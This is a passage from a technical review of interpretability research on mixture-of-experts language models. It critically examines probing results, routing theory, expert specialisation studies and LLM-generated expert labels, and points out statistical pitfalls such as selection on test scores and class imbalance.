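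The router adds to the problem by shrinking the test sets. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, because they wanted to measure what the expert represents on its own inputs. They acknowledge that the router has already coarsely filtered these tokens. A dense layer is tested on 1,250 tokens per concept. If the router spreads tokens evenly, an OLMoE expert is tested on about 156 and a Qwen3-30B-A3B expert on about 78.

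The last column of the table shows how much luck could matter. It gives the typical measured accuracy of the best probe if the probe for every layer and every expert had a true accuracy of 85%, so that no model had an advantage. The calculation assumes that tokens are spread evenly and errors are independent.

| Model | Share of experts run per token | Components to choose from | Average test tokens per component | Typical best accuracy when the true value is 85% |
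|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | – | 16 layers | 1,250 | 87% |
| OLMo-7B | – | 32 layers | 1,250 | 87% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 experts | 312 | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 experts | 156 | 93% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 experts | 156 | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 experts | 78 | 97% |

Luck alone would thus put the MoE models ahead of the dense ones and the sparser MoE models ahead of the others, which is the pattern Herbst and colleagues found. The example exaggerates the effect in one way, since most experts probably have no good detector for a given concept and so aren't serious candidates. But it also understates the effect, because routers spread a concept's tokens unevenly and some experts may receive very few. If an expert has only five test tokens, a probe with a true accuracy of 85% will get all five right 44% of the time.

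Requiring a minimum number of tokens per expert and using a separate set of tokens to choose the best expert before testing it would remove most of the luck. The final version of the paper mentions neither precaution in its account of the probing method and datasets. It describes only the split into training and test data, and the test score used to choose the best expert is also the score reported. Herbst has posted the study's code online (jerryy33, *MoE analysis*). The repository's introductory page doesn't mention these precautions either, but it lists the scripts and the probing results for all 12 models, so other researchers can check whether the code includes steps that the paper leaves out.

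### How routing can raise the F1 score

Filtering by routing can also upset the balance between positives and negatives. The original 5,000 tokens are half positive, but the tokens that reach a particular expert need not be. If a share $p$ of them are positive, a classifier that answers "yes" every time has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.67 when half the tokens are positive, 0.89 when 80% are, and 0.97 when 95% are. If the router sends an expert 570 superscript tokens and 30 others, a probe on that expert can score 0.97 without using any information from its neurons. Logistic regression tends to learn this behavior when the neuron is uninformative, because "yes" is then the best guess.

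Some experts will have the opposite imbalance, with few positives and low scores. These do not offset the inflated scores, because the reported figure comes from the best expert, which tends to be one whose tokens are mostly positive. This does not inflate the scores of dense layers, since all of them are tested on the balanced set. Herbst and colleagues do not mention rebalancing the tokens after the filter.

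A flat, high curve doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because a classifier that always answers "yes" would produce the same curve, scoring the same with one neuron as with 64. The shrinking gap at larger $k$ isn't good evidence either, since the dense models have room to improve and the MoE models are already close to the maximum.

A high score produced this way would still show that the router sends the expert mostly tokens of one kind. That would support the claim that experts have coherent inputs, but it would not show that their neurons are less polysemantic. Probing a dense model on exactly the tokens that an expert received could separate these two claims. If the dense neurons did equally well, the router's filtering would explain the difference in scores.

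Another of the paper's results suggests that an expert with a high score does not necessarily have a special role. Herbst and colleagues counted how many experts in each layer scored within 5% of the best one for a concept, and for some concepts they found dozens in the same layer. This may be because many of the concepts are common. Any expert that processes ordinary text will receive nouns, capital letters and punctuation, and may well have a neuron that responds to them.

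### A second comparison with balanced accuracy

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, repeated the comparison while addressing some of these problems. They probed OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, along with dense models that use similar numbers of parameters per token, for 20 concepts about the kind of answer a user wants, such as a formal or a casual one. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives, so a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 0.5 whatever the balance of the tokens. They also used about 50,000 tokens per class, 20 times as many as Herbst and colleagues.

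The MoE models again did better, and a wide gap remained at $k=1$. Class imbalance cannot produce this gap, so it is the best evidence so far that the difference between the neurons is real. The larger samples also reduce the effect of luck. In the calculation above, 100,000 tokens would reduce OLMoE's typical best accuracy from 94% to 87%, against a true value of 85%. But this probably understates the remaining luck, because there are far fewer independent examples than tokens. The tokens come from responses to 100 queries per concept, and every token in a response has the same label.

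Islam and colleagues also chose the best expert by its test score. They acknowledge that choosing among many components favours MoE models, particularly at $k=1$. Selecting on test data and reporting scores on the same data creates this bias, although they describe doing so as a way to reduce it. They also caution that their MoE and dense models were trained on different data, and that a probe shows whether a concept can be read from a component, not whether the model uses it.

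### Would routing be expected to reduce superposition?

The idea that routing makes neurons cleaner has some theoretical support. When features are rare, a dense network can store them in superposition. An MoE network can instead leave the part that handles a rare feature switched off until the feature appears. Chaudhari and colleagues, who studied toy networks that compress and recover artificial features, argue that this reduces the pressure towards superposition.

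In their networks each input feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An expert $e$ multiplies the input by a matrix $W^e$ to get a shorter vector of $m$ dimensions, then uses the same matrix, transposed, to reconstruct the input. Training reduces the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters designate as important. A feature that an expert stores fully has a weight vector of length about 1, so the squared size of the whole matrix, $\|W^e\|_F^2$, roughly counts the features stored. Chaudhari and colleagues measure superposition as the number of features per dimension,

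$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $k$ is the number of experts that run and $p_e$ reflects how much the network uses expert $e$. A value above 1 means that the features must overlap.

Their main comparison, in which superposition fell as the number of experts rose, used 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The MoE networks tended to stay near 1 feature per dimension. They had 4, 10 and 20 experts and ran 1, 2 and 5 at a time, or 25%, 20% and 25% of the total. Routing sparsity was therefore almost constant, so the trend concerns the number and size of experts. Herbst and colleagues cite the study as showing that superposition falls as routing becomes sparser, but this experiment doesn't test that.

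The measure may also account for some of the trend. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the network uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight after rescaling. If $p_e$ is the probability, the values add up to $k$, so dividing by $k$ gives a proper average. If it is the rescaled weight, the values already add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ would lower the result just because more experts run. In the network with 20 experts, the result would be five times lower.

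Chaudhari and colleagues also tested whether individual experts specialize in particular features. They trained 100 networks with standard random starting weights, each with 10 experts of 10 dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature without interference, 387 stored one, and 152 stored more than one. Experts that stored a feature without interference tended to run when it was present. Those with exactly one such feature handled, on average, 10% of all inputs but 67% of the inputs in which that feature was the only one active. So the router and these experts do adapt to each other. When all features were equally important, the experts stored all of them in superposition.

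Chaudhari and colleagues also show that an MoE network can in principle avoid superposition completely if no input has more active features than an expert has dimensions. Their construction gives every possible combination of active features its own expert, which would require about 17 trillion experts for 100 features and 10 dimensions per expert.

The study has limited bearing on language models because its features are artificial and independent of each other, and its networks have no attention and only one layer of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean only that features do not overlap, so an expert that spread each feature over several neurons could pass their test and still fail a probe at $k=1$.

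*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a dense and an MoE language model, each with five layers and the same number of parameters used per token. Both were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific text, code and children's-style stories. The researchers then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features, on the output of the third layer. The crosscoder had 910 features specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 classed as shared.

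They conclude that the MoE model's representations are more specialised. However, the features found only in the MoE model were active more often than the shared ones, while those found only in the dense model were active less often. Features that are active on more of the text are usually broader, so this result suggests the opposite. They did not examine what the features mean, and some of the supposedly shared features pointed in opposite directions in the two models. The experiment shows that the two designs lead to different representations even with identical data, but not which has the cleaner neurons.

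### From clean neurons to a coherent expert

If every neuron in an expert responded to exactly one concept, each neuron would be easy to describe, but the expert as a whole might still have no short description. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, which could each respond to a different, unrelated concept. One neuron might promote a closing bracket after a LaTeX formula, another might promote "tax" after "income", and the two might never be active together.

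A coherent expert doesn't need clean neurons either. For example, an expert's neurons might all respond to both LaTeX brackets and various kinds of legal text, but the router might never send it legal text. The neurons would look polysemantic in tests on all kinds of text, yet the expert would only close brackets. In both examples, the tokens that reach the expert determine whether it has one function.

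Herbst and colleagues also rely on the premise that routing sends each expert a coherent family of inputs. In the preprint, they wrote that it "logically follows" from this premise and the clean neurons that each expert performs a single higher-level task. In the final version, they wrote that "we should expect" this. Even the weaker claim assumes that the neurons active on those inputs contribute to the same task. For example, tokens from LaTeX documents are a coherent family, but an expert could use some neurons to close brackets in them and others to complete the names of cited authors.

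The probes also give limited support to the premise that most of an expert's neurons respond to one concept each. At $k=1$, each concept's score comes from a single neuron in the best expert. For OLMoE, the results therefore describe at most 58 of about a million neurons, chosen for their high scores. In a summary for general readers, Herbst and colleagues write that individual units in MoE models "tend to respond to one concept at a time", which is a claim about typical neurons. Testing it would require counting how many concepts each neuron responds to in random samples from both kinds of model.

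Two studies have looked at how neurons are grouped within experts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a preliminary look at an MoE model using attribution graphs, which trace how a model's components contribute to a particular prediction. In many layers a single expert dominated, and its neurons tended to share a theme. Drawing conclusions about experts from evidence about their neurons requires this kind of grouping. The graphs also suggested that the model represents a feature as a combination of a few neurons from one expert, which would make the individual neurons polysemantic. The shared expert's neurons were largely polysemantic. These findings come from manual inspection of a handful of graphs.

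In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, covering six MoE models, including versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each of nine groups of text, they ranked neurons by the size of their contributions to the residual stream, after multiplying by the routing weight, and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. The groups covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, some of them in two formats. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different groups shared only 15–24%. The overlap within a group was 22–40 percentage points higher than if the samples had matched only in how many top neurons came from each expert. A given kind of text therefore relies on particular neurons within an expert as well as on particular experts.

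Zhou and colleagues conclude that specialised neurons sit inside experts that each serve several domains. Their figures for OLMoE suggest that this mixing of domains is moderate. For an average group of text, 17% of the experts held a disproportionate number of the neurons that only that group used, and together they held 72% of those neurons. The average expert therefore held a disproportionate number for about 1.6 of the nine groups, and some of the groups may be the same subject in two formats.

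An expert can serve more than one domain and still have a single job. For example, an expert that closes brackets in both code and mathematics would count as serving two domains. If it used separate neurons for each, someone would have to check that both sets do the same thing. Clean neurons make that check easier, but they don't make its result more certain.

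## What the router sends to each expert

Researchers disagree about what the tokens sent to one expert have in common. Some think experts divide text by subject. DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design, includes shared experts to encourage such specialisation, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that text from different domains used different experts in OLMoE. Others think experts divide text by token or by grammar. Mixtral's developers, quoted by Lasy and colleagues, reported no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. The team behind OpenMoE, another 2024 model, found that a token went to much the same experts whatever its context. The disagreement may be partly explained by how often the router chooses. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites an experiment in which routers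 that chose experts for each token often produced experts for shallow syntactic features, while routers that chose once for a whole text produced experts for subjects.

### Similar token vectors go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation that covers both views. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. Their first proposition limits how far the scores of two tokens can differ. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the token vectors and $P$ the router's matrix. Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection that keeps the $r$ strongest directions in a sample of token vectors and drops the rest. Then

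$$\|Px_i - Px_j\| \;\le\; \|P\,\Pi_r\|\;\|\Pi_r(x_i - x_j)\| \;+\; \|P(I-\Pi_r)(x_i - x_j)\|$$

The left side is the difference between the two sets of scores. The first term on the right is the distance between the tokens along the strong directions, multiplied by the most the router can stretch such a distance. The last term covers the weak directions and is usually small. The inequality follows from splitting $x_i - x_j$ into its strong and weak parts and applying the triangle inequality.

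Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layers of five models. Pairs with similar vectors had similar scores, but so did some pairs with different vectors. In their abstract, they call similar vectors "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but these results show they aren't necessary.

Similar scores don't guarantee the same experts either, because the router keeps only the top $k$ and a tiny change can swap the experts just above and below the cut-off. When Wang and colleagues kept the strongest 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The weak directions therefore help determine some of the experts that a token uses.

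Token vectors depend on both the token and its context, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in text about code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had not trained for long enough. They also compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones, and found that texts from the same collection had more similar vectors and used more similar experts than texts from different collections. Someone who compared only these collections would see specialisation by subject.

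They conclude that specialisation comes from the model's representations rather than the routing mechanism. The proposition can't establish this, because it holds for any linear map, even a random one. Training adjusts the router and the token vectors together, so it may have arranged the vectors partly to suit the router.

### How load balancing changes what the router responds to

The second result of Wang and colleagues concerns the training pressure to use all experts equally. Suppose each token vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, and the individual parts average to zero. For $T$ tokens and $N$ experts, they study a simplified load-balancing loss:

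$$L(P) = \Big\|\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(Px_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\,\Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and the loss is zero when every expert has an average routing probability of $1/N$. Softmax is nearly linear for small scores, so the individual parts cancel in the average. This leaves

$$L(P) \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\,\big\|P\mu - c\,\mathbf{1}\big\|^2$$

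where $c$ is the average entry of $P\mu$. To make this small, the router must give the shared part the same score for every expert. An equal addition to every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so the shared part stops affecting the choice of experts.

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the router sends each token to whichever of two experts has the higher score, which is the dot product of the token's vector with the expert's row in $P$. If the rows are (1, 1) and (0, −1), the first expert scores 11 and 9 on the two tokens and the second scores −1 and 1, so the first expert gets both. If the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the experts score 11 and 9 on the first token and 9 and 11 on the second, so each expert gets one. With the second pair of rows, the large coordinate that the tokens share adds the same amount to both experts' scores, so only the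 coordinate that differs between the tokens affects the choice.

Real routers show some of this effect. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing penalty, token vectors become more alike with depth. After layer 11, the router's scores don't become more alike, because the router responds only weakly to the direction the vectors share. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained to balance the load without such a penalty, show no sign of this. Their developers also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

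The result could also explain why experts lose their topic preferences when developers balance the load within small batches, a finding Wang and colleagues cite from earlier work. If a batch contains only legal text, the features that mark the text as legal belong to the shared part, and the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to ignore them. Wang and colleagues have not trained models to test this explanation.

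### Routing patterns that are hard to describe

Three experiments by Wang and colleagues show how poorly the content of a text can predict which experts process it. They took solutions by 60 language models to 30 questions from a mathematics contest and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list. Solutions to the same question by different language models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different questions by the same language model. Two solutions to the same question by the same language model overlapped much more. The language model that wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as the question did.

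The 60% overlap is weak evidence of sharing on its own, because random lists would overlap by about 33% if each contained half of the experts and by 60% if each contained three-quarters. The comparison between conditions is more informative, although all the questions were contest mathematics, so even the "different" questions were closely related in subject.

In another experiment, a model called Ling-mini received pairs of related requests, such as explaining the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts to read both requests in a pair. While it wrote the two answers, its expert use sometimes stayed similar and sometimes diverged sharply, and the prompts gave no indication of which would happen. An analyst who recorded routing only on prompts could therefore miss much of what an expert receives.

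In the last experiment, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts in its late layers to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The routing diverged once the model began to answer the exam question. Wang and colleagues suspect that gpt-oss-20b starts its reasoning with much the same words whatever the prompt, and that its late layers are already preparing those words while it reads. In ERNIE-4.5, which lacks this reasoning format, routing for different prompts did not become nearly as similar.

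These findings are compatible with coherent experts. If tokens that need the same operation have similar vectors, a linear router will send them to the same expert, and that similarity explains how the expert came to perform one operation. For example, an expert that closed brackets would run on solutions to every contest question, with a frequency that depended on the writer's style. The findings do count against the assumption that an expert must specialize in a subject, or that a person can infer which tokens it receives from the topic of a text.

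Linearity also allows an expert to have several unrelated jobs. Suppose a token's vector is roughly a sum of features, $x \approx \sum_f z_f d_f$, where $z_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ and $d_f$ is its direction. If $p_i$ is the router's row for expert $i$, the expert's score is

$$p_i \cdot x \;\approx\; \sum_f z_f\,(p_i \cdot d_f)$$

Any feature that points along $p_i$ raises the score. A feature for bruises and a feature for electronic components could both raise it without having anything else in common.

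### One domain or many narrow topics

Lasy and colleagues ask whether the features that lead the router to select an expert have a common theme. They call a fine-grained topic or construction a micro-domain, such as anatomy, diseases or medical procedures within medicine. Micro-domains far outnumber experts, so each expert must take several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are similar and form one coherent domain. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, they have no common theme.

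Lasy and colleagues favour superposed specialisation mainly because topics that rarely occur together seldom interfere. However, separating related topics prevents an expert from reusing neurons across them. An expert that handled both anatomy and surgery, for example, could use the same neurons for the vocabulary and facts they share. The argument does not establish whether reducing interference helps the model more than this reuse would.

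Their other argument, from load balancing within small batches, applies less clearly to OLMoE because its batches contain about four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects. It would still apply if the developers had balanced the load within small parts of each batch. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for micro-domains. For each expert, they defined a margin, $m_i(x) = s_i - \tau_i$, where $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert when the margin is positive. They estimated each active feature's contribution to the margin and ranked features by how much larger that contribution was when the router selected the expert than when it did not. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept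 the top 20 features for each expert.

A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues expect all 20 to fall into one group if the expert covers a coherent domain. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equal groups would fall into about 16.6. The measured values are about a third of the way from chance to a single group, so experts have some thematic unity, but much less than expected under the domain hypothesis.

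For example, one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b had a mixture of features, including words for physical injuries, punctuation in code and citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

### How far the cluster count depends on the method

The count depends heavily on the number of groups. With 10 groups, random features would fall into about 8.8 of them, and with 500 groups, about 19.6. Lasy and colleagues chose 50 using a standard measure of how well separated the groups are, and report the count only for that number. Groups of unequal size would also lower the count expected by chance. If 10 of the 50 groups held 70% of the features, random features would fall into about 13 groups, and the experts would look less coherent by comparison. Shuffling the actual features among experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

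Predicting exactly one group is also too strict. The researchers define a domain as containing several micro-domains, and a division into 50 groups might well separate diseases from medical procedures. A medical expert would then occupy several groups, though probably not 11, so a count above one doesn't by itself refute the domain hypothesis.

Two other choices probably raise the count. The count gives all 20 features equal weight, even if five related ones account for most of an expert's selections. No two experts may share a feature, so an expert can lose some of its best features to another expert and get weaker ones instead.

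The features capture the router's input imperfectly. Lasy and colleagues report the count only for the deepest layer they tested in each model. In OLMoE, that layer's autoencoder is the worst of their four. It leaves 22% of the variation in the token vectors unexplained, compared with under 1% in layer 3. In gpt-oss-20b, the autoencoder for layer 20 does better, and its features predict routing well. In both models, the autoencoders describe the token vector before the layer's attention step, but the router receives it afterwards, so the features leave out whatever attention adds.

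The clustering also compares features by subject and ignores what the expert does with them. Features for closing brackets in LaTeX, closing tags in XML and closing quotation marks in fiction could fall into three groups, although one expert might do the same thing in all three. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens by meaning or by the operation they need. Their result is therefore strong evidence against experts that each cover one subject, but weaker evidence against experts that each perform one operation.

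### Explanations that list several contexts

Lasy and colleagues used their finding to develop RouterInterp, a method for describing experts. It gives a language model passages grouped by an expert's 45 most predictive features and, for each feature, passages where the feature was active but the router did not select the expert. The model writes one description, which may list several unrelated contexts. Another model then uses the description to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that went to the expert.

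| Description of each expert | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Label written by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp's descriptions had better precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b than descriptions based on common pairs of tokens, so the gain isn't simply due to longer descriptions that match more passages. But their precision was only about 0.47, so more than half of the passages that matched a description contained no token sent to the expert. In a check on 150 examples, people agreed with the judging model about as often as they agreed with each other.

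The scores fit the superposed hypothesis, since descriptions improved as Lasy and colleagues added features. But describing a broad domain might also take many features, and part of the gain may come from passages where the router did not select the expert.

Lasy and colleagues also tested directly for specialization by subject, running gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. Some experts received far more than a proportionate share of their tokens from one source, such as GitHub. But for most pairs of expert and source, the source's share of the expert's tokens was no larger than its share of the whole collection, and the two shares were usually close. The researchers point out that studies of language or safety experts typically show that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does only that task.

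### Experts that every subject uses

If experts divided text by subject, few of them would be important for every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that are important across subjects in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains. For each domain, they ranked the experts by their average router weight at the last token of each question. Experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains became candidates. They kept each candidate that no other candidate beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank across domains. They call the experts kept in a layer its "standing committee".

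Committees had between one and five members and carried up to 70.5% of the routing weight. Equal weighting can also produce large shares. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six routed experts per token, so any four of them would carry 66.7% if the six had equal weights. The table compares the reported shares with this equal-weight value.

| Model and layer | Committee members | Routed experts per token | Reported share of routing weight | Share with equal weights |
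|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 3 | 4 | 6 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 | 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 | 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 | 8 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 | 8 | 44.0% | 37.5% |

The study also reports that each committee member in layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite carried 29.5 times as much weight as the average non-member. The ratio would be 30 even if the six selected experts had equal weights, because most non-members are not selected and so carry no weight. The notable finding is that the same few experts reappear in the top $k$ across domains, not that they outweigh the other experts selected with them.

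The choice of the last token may explain much of this recurrence. Exam questions in a common format tend to end the same way and call for the same kind of answer. Their last tokens should, by the geometric argument, have similar vectors and go to similar experts, even if the router treats the words inside the questions very differently. Load balancing wouldn't prevent this, because last tokens are a tiny part of the text it acts on.

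Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers for which they list both committees, only 8 of the 32 members of the exam-question committees reappear in the web-text committees. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member in total, so some experts seem to be broadly important, but membership mostly depends on the kind of text.

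An expert that every subject uses could still have a single function. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, committee members repeatedly received words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", whereas technical terms went to a wider range of experts. An expert for question words would be as useful in chemistry as in law, and its label would describe grammar instead of a subject.

### Separating subject from token

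Routing differences between subjects could come entirely from vocabulary, since medical text contains words that legal text does not. To measure how much token identity explains, Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from a table of which tokens usually go to which experts. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the table gave an F1 score of 0.56, and autoencoder features gave 0.74. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Token identity therefore predicts routing fairly well in OLMoE, but much less well in gpt-oss-20b.

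Zhou and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary more directly by comparing the same tokens in different kinds of text. For each model, they found 6 to 11 token types that occurred in every sample from all nine groups of text, and ranked neurons by their contributions on those tokens alone. In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups' top neurons rose from 24% to 48%, so shared vocabulary accounts for some of what the groups have in common. Samples from the same group still overlapped by 86%. Across the six models, the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained at 74–91% of its original size, so most of the difference between groups comes from context rather than vocabulary.

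They also found that routing depends on subject more strongly in some models than in others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of 16% of the experts in a layer had a disproportionate number of a group's neurons. These experts received 40% of the routing assignments on new text from the same group, compared with 14% on text from the other groups. In an older model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was less than 4 percentage points.

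Even in Qwen3-30B-A3B, most assignments for a given kind of text went to experts that did not specialise in it. The comparison on shared tokens also ranks neurons, not experts. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from what an expert does with a token rather than from where the router sends it.

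## What each expert writes, and how it is labelled

The tokens that reach an expert limit what it can do, but the expert affects the model only through the vectors it writes to the residual stream. Herbst and colleagues therefore describe each expert by what it writes. They use a language model to propose a label and then to test it.

### From activations to a label

A large routing weight doesn't mean that an expert did much, because a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero. Herbst and colleagues instead measure the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream, including the routing weight. A snippet of text scores as high as its highest-scoring token:

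$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

They took one random snippet of 32 consecutive tokens from each document in the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, legal texts and code, until they had 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 snippets. For each expert, they kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets and split them at random. They gave 20 to the language model that writes the label, used ten as positive examples for testing that label, and used the other ten as negative examples for testing the labels of other experts in the same layer.

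The language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, receives the 20 snippets with every token routed to the expert marked. For up to five of the highest-scoring tokens in each snippet, it also receives the three vocabulary tokens that the expert promoted most. Herbst and colleagues find these with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as the model's final one and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. They ask Gemini for a single hypothesis of 3 to 12 words that describes what the examples have in common. An answer such as "closes LaTeX brackets and also completes surnames" would not fit these instructions, so the method largely assumes that each expert has one role.

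The same model then scores the label. It is given the label and 20 new snippets, ten from the expert and ten from its neighbours, and classifies each snippet by whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score is the F1 of these classifications.

Herbst and colleagues labelled all 1,088 experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8. Qwen3 had the highest average, with many experts above 0.9, while ERNIE's scores were somewhat lower and more variable. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes labels more reliable, but three models from different developers are weak evidence for a trend.

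The final version of the paper does not report applying the same labelling to a dense layer or a block of dense neurons. The scores therefore show how well the method works on experts, but not whether it works better on experts than on anything else.

### How much an F1 score of 0.8 establishes

Broad labels can score well on the test because half of its snippets are positive. A scorer that accepted every snippet would get 0.67, and a label that fitted all ten of an expert's own snippets and five of the ten others would get 0.8.

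Many of the labels are broad. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 22 of the 64 labels that Herbst and colleagues list begin with "mid-word", "mid-to-end word" or "sub-word", and most of these go on to name some mixture of technical terms, scientific names and proper nouns. For example, expert 32 is labelled "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns", and expert 38 "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms". A label that fitted all of an expert's own snippets and a third of its neighbours' would still score about 0.86. A label can therefore score above 0.8 and hardly distinguish an expert from many others in its layer.

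Narrow labels score much lower. A label that fits only one of the ten positive snippets scores at most 0.18, even if it wrongly accepts nothing. This asymmetry helps explain what the reported failures have in common.

### A label that worked and one that failed

The best-known success is expert 17 in layer 15, the last layer of OLMoE. Its label, "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", scored a perfect 1.0. In LaTeX, `\mathbf{k}` prints a bold k, and it often sits inside another pair of braces. The expert writes most strongly on single letters in these expressions, such as C, k, H and R. It promotes tokens such as `}}`, which closes both pairs of braces, and `}}_`, which also starts a subscript.

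The perfect score doesn't by itself show that the expert closes brackets, because a scorer could have separated the positive snippets from the negative ones by checking whether they contained LaTeX. The negative snippets are the ones on which other experts wrote most strongly, and probably few of them contain LaTeX formulas. The tokens that the expert promotes are better evidence, because they fit closing brackets rather than a general role in mathematical text. A harder test would use negative snippets that contain LaTeX but activate a different expert.

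Expert 10 in the same layer, labelled "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs following modal verbs, adverbs, and infinitives", scored only 0.18. The expert becomes active before verbs, for example after "can" or "to", as the label says, but it promotes verbs of all kinds. The 20 snippets behind the label happened to include striking words such as "defeat", "dominate", "prevail" and "successfully", and the language model's label reflected these words instead of the broader pattern. The scorer then applied the label strictly, accepting verbs such as "evade" and "subvert" but rejecting "pull", "do", "call" and "raise", so it recognised only one of the ten positive snippets.

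This failure does not show that the expert is incoherent. A simpler label, such as "predicts verbs after modals, adverbs and infinitives", might have scored well. That label would also describe a very broad task that any model has to do constantly and that many experts may share.

Herbst and colleagues analyse four other failures, and most have the same cause:

| Expert | F1 | What the label required | What the expert also responded to |
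|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 2 | 0.38 | Word endings in brands, proper nouns and technical terms | Anything following beginnings such as "up", "off" and "we" |
| OLMoE, layer 11, expert 5 | 0.46 | The second half of common abbreviations | The beginnings of words, file paths and web addresses |
| Qwen3, layer 24, expert 76 | 0.30 | Philosophical, legal or logical propositions | Explanations and causal reasoning on any subject |
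| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 54 | 0.18 | An explanation after "this" or "that" | Explanations with other subjects |

The expert in layer 11 is the hardest to explain as just a labelling error. In 11 of its 20 snippets, it predicted the "e" in "i.e.". In others, it turned "An" into "Answers" and "j" into "jungle", or added the colon after the drive letter in a file path. All of this could be described as completing a string from its first characters, or equally well as several small jobs that have only the length of the input in common, and the F1 score can't be used to tell which description is right.

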